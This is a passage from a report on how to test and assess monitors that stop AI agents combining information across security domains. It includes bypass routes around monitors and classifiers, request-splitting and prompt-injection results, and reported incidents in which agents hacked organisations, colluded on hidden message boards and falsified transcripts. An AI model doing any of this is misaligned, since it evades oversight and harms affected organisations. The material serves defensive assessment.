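> C = (1 − D) × A

For each pair of transfers, D is 1 if the forbidden one goes through, and A is 1 if the permitted one does. The score C is 1 only if the system blocks the forbidden transfer and completes the permitted one. A check that looked only for a type of sensitive content withheld most of the forbidden values but never scored 1, because it withheld the permitted values too. When the system identified the specific record and enforced the rule in software, about 99% of the pairs scored 1. If a provider reports only how many forbidden transfers its system stopped, the system could also be stopping nearly all the permitted ones.

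When 15 of 16 agents each held part of a record, the monitor could not connect the parts in 19 of 168 runs (11%), even though it had access to every field. It let those transfers continue. Blocking them would have been safer but would also have stopped permitted work. The effect depended on the models and was statistically significant for only one of seven teams. Adding agents that held no part of the record made no difference, so a test with 12 agents is harder than one with three only if more of them hold a part.

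When the researchers replaced a check for exact text with one that first decoded disguised text, fewer forbidden transfers went through in 22 of 40 comparisons. More went through in eight, because the new check missed some cases that the old one would have caught. A provider that improves its monitor's detection of paraphrased text should therefore retest it with copied text.

Splitting up a request can also defeat the safeguards around agents. Tallam cites a study in which this succeeded 71% of the time across 14 enterprise scenarios.

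### What a rise from 48% to 93% measures

A monitor needs some way to connect the pieces. PCAS, the system described in *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026), records every message, tool call and result in a graph that shows which depends on which. Before an agent acts, PCAS traces everything the action depends on, checks what it finds against written rules, and blocks the action if it breaks one.

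The best-known result is a rise in policy compliance from 48% without PCAS to 93% with it, across six customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. Three models each attempted every task five times with PCAS and five times without, for 90 runs in each condition. In one task, a customer asks to cancel a flight booked by accident, which the airline's policy doesn't allow, and then changes the reason to a "change of plans". Without PCAS, the agents had the policy only as written instructions and often gave in.

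The figures are the share of runs in which the agent completed the task correctly, not detection rates. With PCAS, six of the 90 runs failed, all through ordinary mistakes such as choosing the wrong payment method rather than rule violations. The researchers chose the six tasks because these tend to provoke violations. A later version of the paper, which calls the system FORGE, covers all 164 tasks in the two areas. Average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the shop tasks. The two versions are not strictly comparable, because in the later one the agents kept the written policy even when the monitor was running. Still, an assessor who sees the 93% in a provider's brochure should ask for the broader result.

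None of those tasks involves combining information into something more sensitive, but another of the paper's tests comes closer. In it, an agent with access to files from Unclassified to Top Secret reads a document containing planted instructions to email secret merger plans to an outsider. A written instruction not to leak data failed in all five runs. PCAS prevented the leak in all five runs under each of three configurations. One configuration, the *toxic flow* rule, lets the agent read everything but blocks an email to an outsider if it depends on both untrusted text and sensitive data. The logistics rule similarly permits each input on its own but forbids the combination, and officials could write it in the same rule language.

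In the later customer-service tests, the median check took less than a millisecond. If alerts in the logistics example arrive late, the wait for another domain's log is a more likely cause than the check itself.

Palumbo and colleagues guarantee enforcement only if every relevant action passes through the monitor and the recorded facts are accurate. Seeded tests should therefore include routes that the provider says are closed, and testers should count bypasses separately from wrong decisions. Tallam cites an evaluation of Claude Code's permission system that found both problems. In deliberately ambiguous scenarios, the system missed 81.0% of the cases it should have flagged, and 36.8% of the actions that changed something never reached its classifier because the agent carried them out by editing files.

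### Why a perfect score against hidden instructions is not enough

Providers are more likely to have results on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) tested FIDES, a Microsoft system that labels data and checks the labels before each tool call. With suitable rules, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and banking work. With the checks switched off, attacks succeeded against every design tested, including FIDES. On average, FIDES completed 8% more tasks with the model GPT-4o, and 16% more with o1, than a basic agent under the same kind of rules.

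This is strong evidence about hidden instructions, but not much evidence about aggregation. One kind of label in FIDES lists the people who may read an item, and combined data keeps only the readers that all its sources share. If the planner in the logistics example may read all four datasets, the planner may also read the combination, so FIDES would deliver the assessment. Costa and colleagues note that designers could extend the system to check rules against the whole history of a task. Those rules could include one about three datasets, but the benchmark results do not test such a rule.

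FIDES also has a feature that helps defend against attackers but could allow unauthorised aggregation. A separate model can read untrusted text and return only a yes or no. A rule may then allow the agent to act on that answer, because one bit gives an attacker very little influence. But in the logistics example, the planner could learn from a one-bit answer that the unit will not have enough vehicles.

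The system does not cover indirect leaks either. Someone who can see which tools an agent calls, and in what order, may be able to infer part of what it read. A seeded test that inspects only message text would miss such leaks too.

### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a monitor passes 100 independent seeded tests without a miss. Its true miss rate m could still be above zero, because a monitor that misses one combination in 50 has a reasonable chance of passing 100 tests. The usual upper limit is the miss rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

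> (1 − m)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05
>
> m = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

At 95% confidence, the monitor misses at most about 3% of combinations like those tested. With many tests, dividing three by the number of tests gives nearly the same limit.

| Tests without a miss | Upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

A single miss in 100 tests raises the upper limit on the miss rate to 4.7%, and two misses raise it to 6.2%. On their own, the five clean runs for each PCAS configuration are consistent with a miss rate of up to 45%. The system's fixed rules give a further reason to trust it that doesn't depend on the number of runs.

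A limit of 3% may not be very reassuring, because a monitor that misses 3% of real aggregations would miss about 22 a year if two occurred each day.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real cases. A hundred rewordings of the same combination are closer to one test than to a hundred, because one broken tool can make them all fail. An overall figure can also hide weak evidence about one type of case. If only five of the 100 tests use 12 agents over 29 days, the provider has shown a limit of 3% overall but 45% for the long, complicated cases that are hardest to detect.

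The count should include only runs in which the forbidden combination occurred. In another experiment by Zhang and colleagues, models wrote the fragments themselves, and other models combined them. The monitor that saw everything let no forbidden transfer through in 60 pairs of runs, which suggests an upper limit of 4.9% on its miss rate. But those pairs used only 12 scenarios, and 12 independent tests would give a limit of 22%. The protected information also reached the point of a forbidden transfer in only three pairs, so the monitor had only three chances to fail, which gives a limit of 63%.

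Testers can check whether a monitor prevented forbidden actions by running the same cases with its blocking switched off. In a test with simulated office tools, the unprotected agents carried out the forbidden action in 21 of 24 scenarios, and the protected agents in none. In a comparison using a different model, the unprotected agents attempted too few forbidden actions for the researchers to conclude anything about prevention.

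### False alarms when real cases are rare

Suppose the three logistics domains together run 20,000 workflows a day, and two of these produce a forbidden combination. The monitor detects 95% of real combinations and raises a false alarm for 1% of harmless workflows. On an average day, it produces:

> real alerts: 2 × 0.95 = 1.9
>
> false alerts: 19,998 × 0.01 ≈ 200
>
> share of alerts that are real: 1.9 ÷ 201.9 ≈ 0.9%

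Fewer than one alert in 100 is real. If each takes ten minutes to investigate, investigating them all takes almost 34 hours of work a day, more than four people can do in eight-hour shifts. After weeks of false alarms, those people may start closing alerts without reading them properly.

Catching more real combinations would hardly raise the share of alerts that are real. Even if the monitor caught every one, that share would be only 1%. Reducing false alarms would raise it much more.

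| False-alarm rate | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4,000 | 0.05% |
| 1% | 200 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 20 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 2 | 49% |

The top row is plausible. Ji and colleagues report that IsolateGPT, an earlier system that keeps an agent's tools apart, had false-alarm rates of up to 20% on tasks that use several tools. Their own system, SEAgent, had very low rates in most scenarios. Cross-domain work nearly always involves several tools, so a provider should report its false-alarm rate for multi-tool tasks separately.

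When a monitor blocks actions as well as reporting them, each false alarm also stops legitimate work. In the later version of their paper, Palumbo and colleagues report that, on AgentDojo, a rule based on the sources of data cut successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%. The share of harmless tasks that agents completed also fell, from 83.7% to 62.5%. Under a cruder label rule, agents completed 33.2% of those tasks. An official in charge of the logistics agents would have to decide whether the people who move the vehicles could accept a similar loss.

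The permitted twins alone cannot establish a low false-alarm rate. To show at 95% confidence that the rate is no more than 0.1%, a provider needs about 3,000 harmless workflows with no false alarms. Live traffic can supply them because almost all of it is harmless, but someone has to investigate each alert to find out whether it was false.

Many providers will put a second filter between the monitor and the security officer. Suppose it removes 95% of the false alerts and 5% of the real ones. About ten false alerts and 1.8 real ones remain each day, so 15% of the alerts the officer sees are real, but overall detection has fallen from 95% to about 90%. A seeded test has to follow the alert all the way to the officer, because the provider claims the alert will reach the officer.

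### Combinations that nobody wrote down

The seeded tests include only combinations listed in the classification guide, so a monitor can score 100% without being tested on any others.

*Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests how large this gap could be. It describes an agent that starts with little more than a person's name and employer and searches public sources. The agent produced personal profiles with over 90% factual accuracy, each in under ten minutes and for less than $3, and outperformed human analysts. In an example from the paper, someone posts a conference acceptance email with the name blacked out and mentions good food near campus in another post. The website shows which city the posts come from, and that city has only one university. The conference's public list of accepted papers then supplies the name.

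The study measures how well an agent combines information from public web pages. It did not measure detection or use government records. But officials could use such an agent to look for gaps in their list, at a few dollars a search. On a protected system, it could search the four logistics datasets for conclusions that should be Secret, and the classification authority could add any new combination to the guide.

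Officials can also estimate how many combinations their list is missing by having two teams search separately. Suppose one team finds 40 sensitive combinations, the other finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The second team rediscovered 24 of the first team's 40, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all sensitive combinations, the total is about 50. The two lists together contain 46, so about four are still missing. This estimate is probably too low, because both teams are likely to miss the combinations that are hard to notice, so an assessor can use it to argue that a list is incomplete but not that it is complete.

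### Tests that a model can recognise

A language model can sometimes recognise that it is in a test and may then behave differently. Tidy documents, invented names and a lack of everyday clutter can all reveal a test. The effect depends on which part of the system contains the model. Software that compares source labels with a list treats test and real traffic alike, but a monitor that uses a language model to judge whether a message looks sensitive might treat an obvious test message more strictly than a real one.

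The working agents can also distort a result. An operations agent that recognises a test might decline to open unit 31's readiness report. The monitor then has no combination of information to detect, but a careless tester would still record a success for it.

Replaying recorded actions, as Zhang and colleagues did, gives the monitor the same sequence of reads and messages every time, so any miss is due to the monitor and not to the working agents' choices. A replay can't show which combinations the agents would produce on their own. Testers can also run the same task twice, telling the agents in one run that it is a test. Different results show that recognising a test matters, but matching results may mean only that the agents recognised the test both times.

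Unannounced tests in live operation work better. The agency adds unit 31's records to the real datasets, and an ordinary account makes ordinary requests about the unit over several weeks. Only a few people know about the test. It also covers the staff who read the alerts, who can't prepare for it either.

During a live test, someone has to step in before a planner books real transport for a unit that doesn't exist. Afterwards, the testers have to remove unit 31 from the agents' memories, or it may turn up in later answers. Live tests are also slow. At two a week, a year gives 104 tests, and if the monitor misses none, the upper limit on its miss rate is 2.8%. That figure holds only if the system stayed the same all year. If the provider replaced the model in June, the tests from January to May apply to a system that no longer runs. Running a short set of tests after every change, with unannounced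 tests in between, mostly solves this problem.

People can also tune a system to its tests. A provider that writes its own tests knows on which routes the monitoring works and may choose those without meaning to deceive. The agency should therefore write the tests, keep them from the provider and replace them after use. Because the provider knows which tools, memories and gateways the agents use, it could reasonably list all the routes and leave the agency to choose which to test. The agency's tests will miss whatever its classification guide misses, so people who did not write the guide should write some of the tests.

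### From airline bookings to classified networks

In the February tests of PCAS, the customer-service runs averaged between 33 and 138 seconds, depending on the model and task type. The combination in the logistics example takes nine days to form, so the benchmark results provide little evidence about whether labels survive that long.

The published experiments also gave monitors access that a government monitor may not have. PCAS receives events from all the agents it watches, and the successful monitor in *Deny Without Disabling* could read every fragment. Its score of 0 in 480 shows what a monitor can do when it has all the fragments. In the logistics example, three authorities would first have to agree to share the fragments.

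In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the protected record existed from the start, and the monitor could compare the reassembled version with it. A monitor would have no such record to compare with the logistics assessment, which doesn't exist until an agent writes it.

A provider can make its tests more realistic by running them on a copy of the real system, with the same gateways, log delays and models as the three domains, but with invented records. The copy will still lack the volume and disorder of daily work. Live tests have both, but only the agency and its ally can arrange them, because nobody else can put unit 31 into all three domains.

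## What real deployments and incidents show

There is no publicly confirmed case of an AI agent combining information across security domains on a government system without authorisation. In the nearest cases, agents acted outside their permitted tasks, or faults gave someone wider access than intended. These cases are still useful evidence because nobody staged them, and they show how long unauthorised activity can go unnoticed and which records eventually revealed it.

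### A personal coding agent on a Pentagon network

On 29 October 2026, WIRED reported that an Accenture contractor had connected a personal Claude Code account to a US defence department system. The Vanguard USA's *Contractor's Claude agent ran on a DOD network, WIRED says* (2026) summarises the allegations, which rest on unnamed sources. The system is on NIPRNet, the department's unclassified network, and several intelligence agencies use it. The agent reportedly ran there for two months before anyone identified it. It also appears to have sent the contractor's login details, passwords and a map of NIPRNet to an outside website.

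Accenture says it met its legal and contractual obligations and that an independent investigation found the allegations to be without merit. The company did not name the investigators or clarify whether its denial covers the connection and the transfer of data, according to IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* (2026). The Pentagon declined to comment on its systems. TechRadar's *It's 100 percent a national security threat* describes the leak of login details as confirmed, but the other two accounts describe it only as apparent. An assessor should treat the whole episode as an allegation.

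Jake Williams, a former National Security Agency hacker, warned that seemingly unclassified details can reveal something classified when aggregated. The network map could be an example, because it shows how systems connect, which a list of the machines would not. No official has said publicly that the map would be classified, and there is no public evidence that the agent reached a classified network. It is also unclear whether the agent drew on more than one security domain, since agencies that share a system may also share a policy.

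None of the three accounts identifies who noticed the agent or which record revealed it. An ordinary access log might not have revealed it, because the contractor reportedly gave the agent their own login. If the log recorded only account names, the agent's activity would have appeared under the contractor's name. A provider's claim about its "listed agents" would also have remained true, because the list would not include a contractor's personal agent. The official therefore needs separate evidence about unlisted agents, such as a record of connections from the network to AI companies' servers.

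WIRED's sources also said that Accenture did not initially report the incident, although contractors must report such incidents within 72 hours of discovering them. IBTimes UK notes that nobody has publicly established whether that duty applied here. Even where it applies, the deadline starts at discovery, so it doesn't limit how long an agent can run unnoticed.

### Services Australia and the AI Security Institute

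In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked an internal model to research medical spending. The company says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* describes the report to the national cyber security centre.

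| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens non-public files | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email | 84 |
| 14 September | Staff begin to check the reported weakness | 87 |
| 15 September | The agency informs the cyber security centre | 88 |
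| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |

The Australian government put the delay before the email at 84 days, counting from 18 June, the US date when the agent opened the files, to 10 September, the Australian date when the email arrived. In a single time zone, the delay is 83 days. One day matters little here, but the same mistake could cause a monitor that applies a 30-day limit to logs from several countries to miss a combination of data.

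OpenAI found the incident during a retrospective review of its own records, which covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The published timeline contains no earlier alert from Services Australia. Faster detection could have shortened the first 54 days, but not the 29 days that OpenAI then took to send an email. The email went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day and that also received hoaxes. A provider that measures its reporting time should therefore include the time until the responsible officer reads the alert.

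The accounts differ on what the agent changed. Services Australia said the agent wrote files to an internal server, but investigators were still examining that claim when Tom's Hardware reported it. OpenAI mentioned only a small test file in its email. The government initially said that OpenAI's systems had also been active on three other public-sector sites. Dünya's *OpenAI ajanı devlet portalına girdi* reports that later checks found normal access to public information there.

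The website's log would be the best evidence of what the agent wrote. If Services Australia kept such logs for 90 days, the entries for 19 June would have been deleted three days after its staff began checking on 14 September, and before the Prime Minister's office heard.

CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment* describes an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. On 28 July, AISI noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems and contained the incident within about an hour. Agents in a cyber security evaluation had taken unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Investigators examined 122 runs and found 19 such actions in ten of them. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, but the project's maintainer rejected it.

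AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It stressed that no AI system had escaped from its test environment, and asked people to interpret the incident with caution. The test conditions were deliberately permissive and included access to the open internet.

AISI's response time of one hour can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 84 days, because the hour is counted from when AISI noticed the transfers and the 84 days from the access itself. CIR Magazine does not report how long the agents had been acting outside the test before AISI noticed. A provider could truthfully advertise containment within an hour for an incident that had gone unnoticed for months.

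AISI was also in a better position to respond, because it ran both the agents and the systems they were using. In the Australian case, OpenAI had the agent's records and Services Australia had the website's. The three logistics domains are more like the Australian case, because each holds only part of the evidence. AISI's warning sign would not have worked in the logistics domains either, because on day 9 the operations agent sends one short message, which a monitor of data volumes would not flag.

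### METR's reconstruction of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber security test attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let three outsiders examine its records, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI meant them to work in isolation. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack. The attack began on 11 July, and Hugging Face says it cut off the agents’ access on 13 July.

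The investigators had to work out which agent had learned what from which other agent. Anyone investigating the logistics example would have to do the same, although these investigators were not looking for classified combinations of information.

| What the investigators had | What they lacked |
|---|---|
| Six days at OpenAI's premises, over three visits | Direct access to data on OpenAI's systems |
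| About 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning | Recorded times for individual actions |
| A copy of the main message board | A full record of messages exchanged elsewhere |
| Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | Any way to run the main model involved |

The investigators could request more data, and this changed the investigation. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the attack. After the investigators pointed out that the data was incomplete, OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts from agents that had interacted with the message board. Searching for signs of an attack would be a poor way to investigate aggregation, because it would miss the transcript of an agent that supplied one harmless piece of a forbidden combination and showed no sign of wrongdoing.

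To check how complete their data was, Wijk and colleagues reconciled it with the board by drawing 100 messages at random and searching the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The transcripts contained only a little over 90% of that activity, because many were missing some of the agent's actions.

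That is enough to describe an attack by 700 agents, which left thousands of traces, but it would be much less adequate for the logistics rule, which depends on three reads. If a log lost 10% of reads at random, it would hold all three for only about 73% of combinations (0.9³). OpenAI supplied both sets of records, so the comparison was not fully independent.

About 7% of the transcripts also contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified. All the examples Wijk and colleagues found were small experiments and easy to recognise. They found no case in which an agent had successfully deleted or edited messages or past transcripts, but could not rule it out. OpenAI says agents had administrator access to servers behind the message board by 19 July, and it made the copy on 20 July. Outside timestamps could have revealed later changes to the transcripts, but not entries that were false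 from the start.

Most transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so the investigators relied on AI agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. One of the analysis agents missed a large amount of data, and the investigators did not realise this for some time. They also say they could not rule out deliberate deception by the analysis agents. An assessor who receives a similar analysis should find out which model analysed the logs and how many of its findings a person checked against them.

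The agreed questions covered what the agents did and why, but not the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach or the company's planned remedies. OpenAI says that agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May, but the investigation did not cover those earlier incidents. The investigation therefore provides good evidence of how the agents behaved, but little evidence of how well OpenAI's monitoring would detect such behaviour.

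Its independence is also open to dispute. METR took no payment, but the investigators used roughly $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI for the analysis. OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The investigators state that the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They also acknowledge that some drafting and redaction decisions were influenced by their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, blamed OpenAI for very restrictive terms and called for the kind of access that US transport accident investigators have.

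METR had described a broader inquiry that would also trace the causes of such behaviour to a model's training and examine the planned remedies. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, that inquiry could take weeks or months. An authorising official who needs an answer sooner can ask for a narrow investigation, provided that it covers whether the provider's monitors detected anything.

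### Faults in ordinary operation

Ordinary faults may be more relevant to aggregation than agents that attack other companies, because the logistics example involves no attack. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes nine AI agents in use at a healthcare technology company. Another agent audited them, searching their machines for exposed passwords and access keys, loose file permissions and inconsistent settings. Its first audit, on 11 March 2026, found four high-severity problems, including one machine with 12 access keys in a file that runs when a user logs in. Automated procedures fixed all four the same day, but several medium-severity problems remained open.

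All four problems concerned access keys or file permissions. Such problems can increase the risk of aggregation, because an agent that finds another agent's keys can read more datasets. But the audit did not cover which data the agents read or combined, so it could not have detected a forbidden combination.

Maiti calls this a 90-day deployment, but the dated stages cover only 36 days, from 3 February to 11 March. The machines had no audit logging until a software update on 9 March. Unless other records exist, nobody could now reconstruct what the agents combined in the first five weeks. A provider that cites months of trouble-free operation as evidence should therefore say when logging began.

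Maiti also points out that the auditing agent is the most attractive target, because it can reach every machine. The same would apply to a monitor with access to all three logistics domains. In the healthcare deployment, the auditing agent's actions go into a log that it cannot change or delete. This protects the evidence if someone takes over the agent, but it does not prevent the takeover.

The gateway fault that Tallam reports silently gave a failed session a wider scope. It was one of three faults that developers found on the same production platform while stabilising the software, and no attacker was involved. The paper describes the wider scope as the user's, but an agent working for that user might inherit it.

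In another fault, the platform reported that a user had entered a restricted workspace even when it had failed to apply the restriction. The audit record therefore showed a delegation that did not exist. A hash chain would have preserved this false entry. An assessor could detect the fault by comparing the restriction in the log with the one the data platform applied.

The remaining fault concerned add-on components that contained agents. The platform checked each component's credentials but not whether the component was running the approved software, so an unverified version could have presented valid credentials. The developers fixed this by building the components from attested software. They fixed the other two faults by making the platform refuse access whenever it could not apply the restriction. Testers can check such a fix by deliberately breaking the link between a session and its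 workspace and confirming that the next request fails.

Tallam does not say how long the faults lasted or how many requests they affected, and acknowledges that three cases from one system do not prove the paper's general model. The cases do show that competent engineers can build a system that grants too much access and records that access as normal. In the logistics example, a fault like this could let the partner agent read supply stocks as well as deployment dates.

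### Which records revealed the problems

Providers found several of these incidents by reviewing old records. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that Anthropic only discovered the hacks after it reviewed more than 141,000 evaluation runs. Such a review can find what live monitoring missed if the records still exist and reviewers know what to look for.

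The affected organisations often did not notice the incidents. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports in its headline that two of the three organisations in Anthropic's disclosure had not detected the intrusion. An opinion piece in TechRadar mentions another case, in which a fabricated tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. The receiving system's log may be the more independent record, but it is useful only if someone examines it.

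The same article, which criticises the US incident practices of October 2026, recommends replaying an incident against the monitors before switching the agent back on, which turns a past failure into a seeded test. A provider whose monitor missed an unauthorised combination of records could replay the original reads and messages, with invented records in place of the real ones, and show that the repaired monitor reports the combination. This would be much stronger evidence than a written assurance that the fault no longer exists.

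### Why the cases give no rate

AISI found unauthorised actions in ten of 122 runs, or about 8%. Anthropic's three incidents in more than 141,000 runs come to about 0.002%, almost 4,000 times lower. This difference is weak evidence about whose agents behave better, because AISI counted any autonomous action involving real people or organisations, in tests with deliberately permissive conditions, whereas Anthropic's figure counts only break-ins.

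Counts of incidents vary by source. According to the TechRadar article, four AI companies disclosed roughly 30 between July and October 2026, but its author counted over 80. Neither figure measures unauthorised aggregation.

Unauthorised aggregation is also harder to notice than a break-in. Every read may be permitted, the messages may be short, and no outside victim complains. The lack of confirmed public cases is therefore weak evidence that it is rare. Suppose each incident independently had a one-in-ten chance of someone noticing it and making it public. The chance that the public would hear of none after 28 incidents is:

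> 0.9²⁸ ≈ 0.052

If each incident had a one-in-ten chance of being made public, there would be about a 5% chance that 28 incidents could occur without any becoming public. The chance of publication is probably lower on classified networks, where officials may keep a discovered incident secret, so a lack of public reports would be compatible with many more incidents there.

A provider can do better on its own system, because seeded tests estimate the share of combinations that its monitor catches. If the monitor catches 60% in realistic tests and investigators confirm 12 real cases in a year, about 20 probably occurred:

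> 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20

The estimate is rough because there are so few cases, and it covers only listed combinations on routes that the tests included. It still gives the authorising official a number for what probably went unseen, which can't be obtained from any of the public incidents.

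## How government assessment schemes examine the evidence

A government assessment scheme determines how an assessor examines a provider's evidence, how often the assessor returns and who makes the final decision. Governments wrote most of these schemes for computer systems in general, and the published requirements hardly cover AI agents that combine permitted information. An agency that wants an assessor to look for this usually has to ask.

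### Examine, interview and test

US federal assessors work from SP 800-53A, NIST's guide to checking the controls in SP 800-53. The current edition is Revision 5, Pillitteri's *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2022). When NIST announced the draft, it wrote that assessments are "not about checklists, simple pass/fail results, or generating paperwork" (NIST, 2021). The guide gives assessors three methods.

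| Method | What the assessor does | Use in the logistics example |
|---|---|---|
| Examine | Reads documents, watches activities, inspects mechanisms | Reads the three-dataset rule, the monitor's settings and a month of joined logs |
| Interview | Questions individuals or groups | Asks the security officer what happened to the last ten alerts |
| Test | Makes the system do something under set conditions and compares the result with what should happen | Stages a combination about unit 31 and waits for the alert |

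The wording for the last method comes close to the glossary entry in NIST's *Test*, and a seeded test fits it exactly.

Each method has three levels of depth: basic, focused and comprehensive. NIST's *Assessment Cases Overview* explains how the levels differ for documents. At the basic level, an assessor *reviews* a document for required content and obvious errors. At the focused level, the assessor *studies* it in more detail. At the comprehensive level, the assessor *analyses* it thoroughly enough to have significant grounds for confidence. The overview accompanies worked examples for an older revision, and the group that wrote them has disbanded, but NIST still allows assessors to use them as models.

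Depth makes a large difference in the logistics example. A basic review would find a working three-dataset alarm in each domain, but an assessor would probably have to follow message 4410 from one domain to the next to notice what the operations monitor misses. Under SP 800-53A, a basic test treats the system as a closed box, while deeper tests use knowledge of its internal design. An assessor who knows which search tool fails to log its reads can send a test combination through that tool.

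Coverage, meaning how much the assessor looks at, has levels too. Basic coverage is a representative sample, focused coverage adds specific items that matter to the question, and comprehensive coverage takes a larger sample still. A representative sample is a poor way to look for rare events. If two of the 20,000 workflows on an average day produce a forbidden combination, the chance that a random sample of 100 includes at least one is:

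> 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01

The assessor would need to sample about 30,000 workflows to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one real case. Choosing workflows that cross domains and staging the forbidden combinations would take far less work.

NIST also advises assessors to consider the order of their checks, since the result of one can help with another. They should examine what the log entries contain before how staff review them. If the entries do not link outputs to inputs, no reviewer could find the combination on day 9.

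Automated checks also count as tests. NIST (2016) describes *defect checks*, which compare a desired state or behaviour with the actual one. A nightly script that confirms all three monitors have the right rules compares states, so it would pass every time while the monitors kept missing the combination. A script that stages a combination each night would fail on the first night because it compares behaviour.

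NIST lets an organisation choose which methods to use on each control, weighing cost against the confidence it needs. A provider can therefore truthfully say that an assessor assessed its monitoring under SP 800-53A even if the assessor only read a policy and spoke to two members of staff. The assessment plan should show the method, depth and coverage for each control, but an official who reads only the result will not know what the assessor did.

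### The official's decision under SP 800-37

The assessor's report then goes to the authorising official. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-37, 2018) describes the process from choosing controls to continuous monitoring. Its "authorize" step exists to make a senior official accountable for the risk, according to NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016). The official receives a package with an executive summary, a security and privacy plan, one or more assessment reports, and a plan of action with milestones for fixing known weaknesses.

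At CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, the assessment report must cover the strengths and weaknesses of the controls and recommend ways to reduce risk or close gaps. For the operations domain, a useful report would state that the monitor has no access to the sources behind an incoming summary. The plan of action would then set a deadline for logistics to start sending those sources with each message.

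The package usually concerns one system, but the forbidden combination spans three, so three officials could each approve a system that has no serious fault of its own. SP 800-37 allows for a *joint authorisation*, in which several officials share responsibility for a system, and this suits the logistics agents better than three separate decisions. But an allied organisation has its own rules and may not want to sign. The operations official could still act alone and approve the agent on condition that it opens no message that lacks a list of sources.

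### Repeated validation under FedRAMP 20x

FedRAMP is the US programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies' unclassified data. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced the current rules in June 2026. A provider can seek a *Rev5* certification, which uses lists of SP 800-53 controls, or a *20x* certification, which uses Key Security Indicators. An indicator is an outcome, such as "Logs are persistently reviewed and audited", and the provider decides how to achieve and measure it. Certifications run from Class A, with the fewest requirements, to Class D. When the rules came out, FedRAMP had not yet begun its 20x pilot for Class D.

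A provider with a 20x Class C certification must have an independent assessor examine all the indicators at least once a year. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires the assessor to *verify* that the provider has implemented what it documented and *validate* that this has the intended effect. Both require a technical examination of the measures themselves, including the code where appropriate, and not just of documents or screenshots. In FedRAMP's firewall example, the assessor verifies that the blocking rules are in place and validates that traffic is blocked. For the logistics monitor, the assessor would verify that the three-dataset rule is loaded and validate that a staged combination reaches the security officer.

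FedRAMP also wants assessors to examine how a reported result is produced. Its advice for 20x assessors has seven questions for tracing a result from end to end, and they work well for a joint monitor over the three logistics domains.

| What the assessor traces | What the answer might be |
|---|---|
| The resources and data in scope | Four datasets, three agents with their memories, and every route between the domains |
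| The origin of the source data | Logs from the agents' harnesses and from the data platforms |
| How the provider collects and transforms it | Each domain hashes its unit names and sends its entries every hour |
| The code, thresholds and human decisions behind the result | The three-dataset rule, the 30-day limit and the officer's verdict on each alert |
| What counts as failure | A staged combination without an alert, or an output without recorded sources |
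| How the provider notices and responds when validation fails | An alarm if a domain stops sending entries, and a deadline for repair |
| Whether the final report keeps the result and its context | The miss rate appears with the number of tests and the routes they used |

Under the advice, assessors should look beyond the dashboard, because a green status can hide missing accounts or faulty integrations. On day 9, a dashboard would have shown green for all three separate monitors. A red status can be better evidence, because it can show that the checking process works. For example, if reconciliation finds seven reads that no agent logged, the indicator fails but the process has done its job. FedRAMP asks assessors to distinguish this case from one where the process gives unreliable results.

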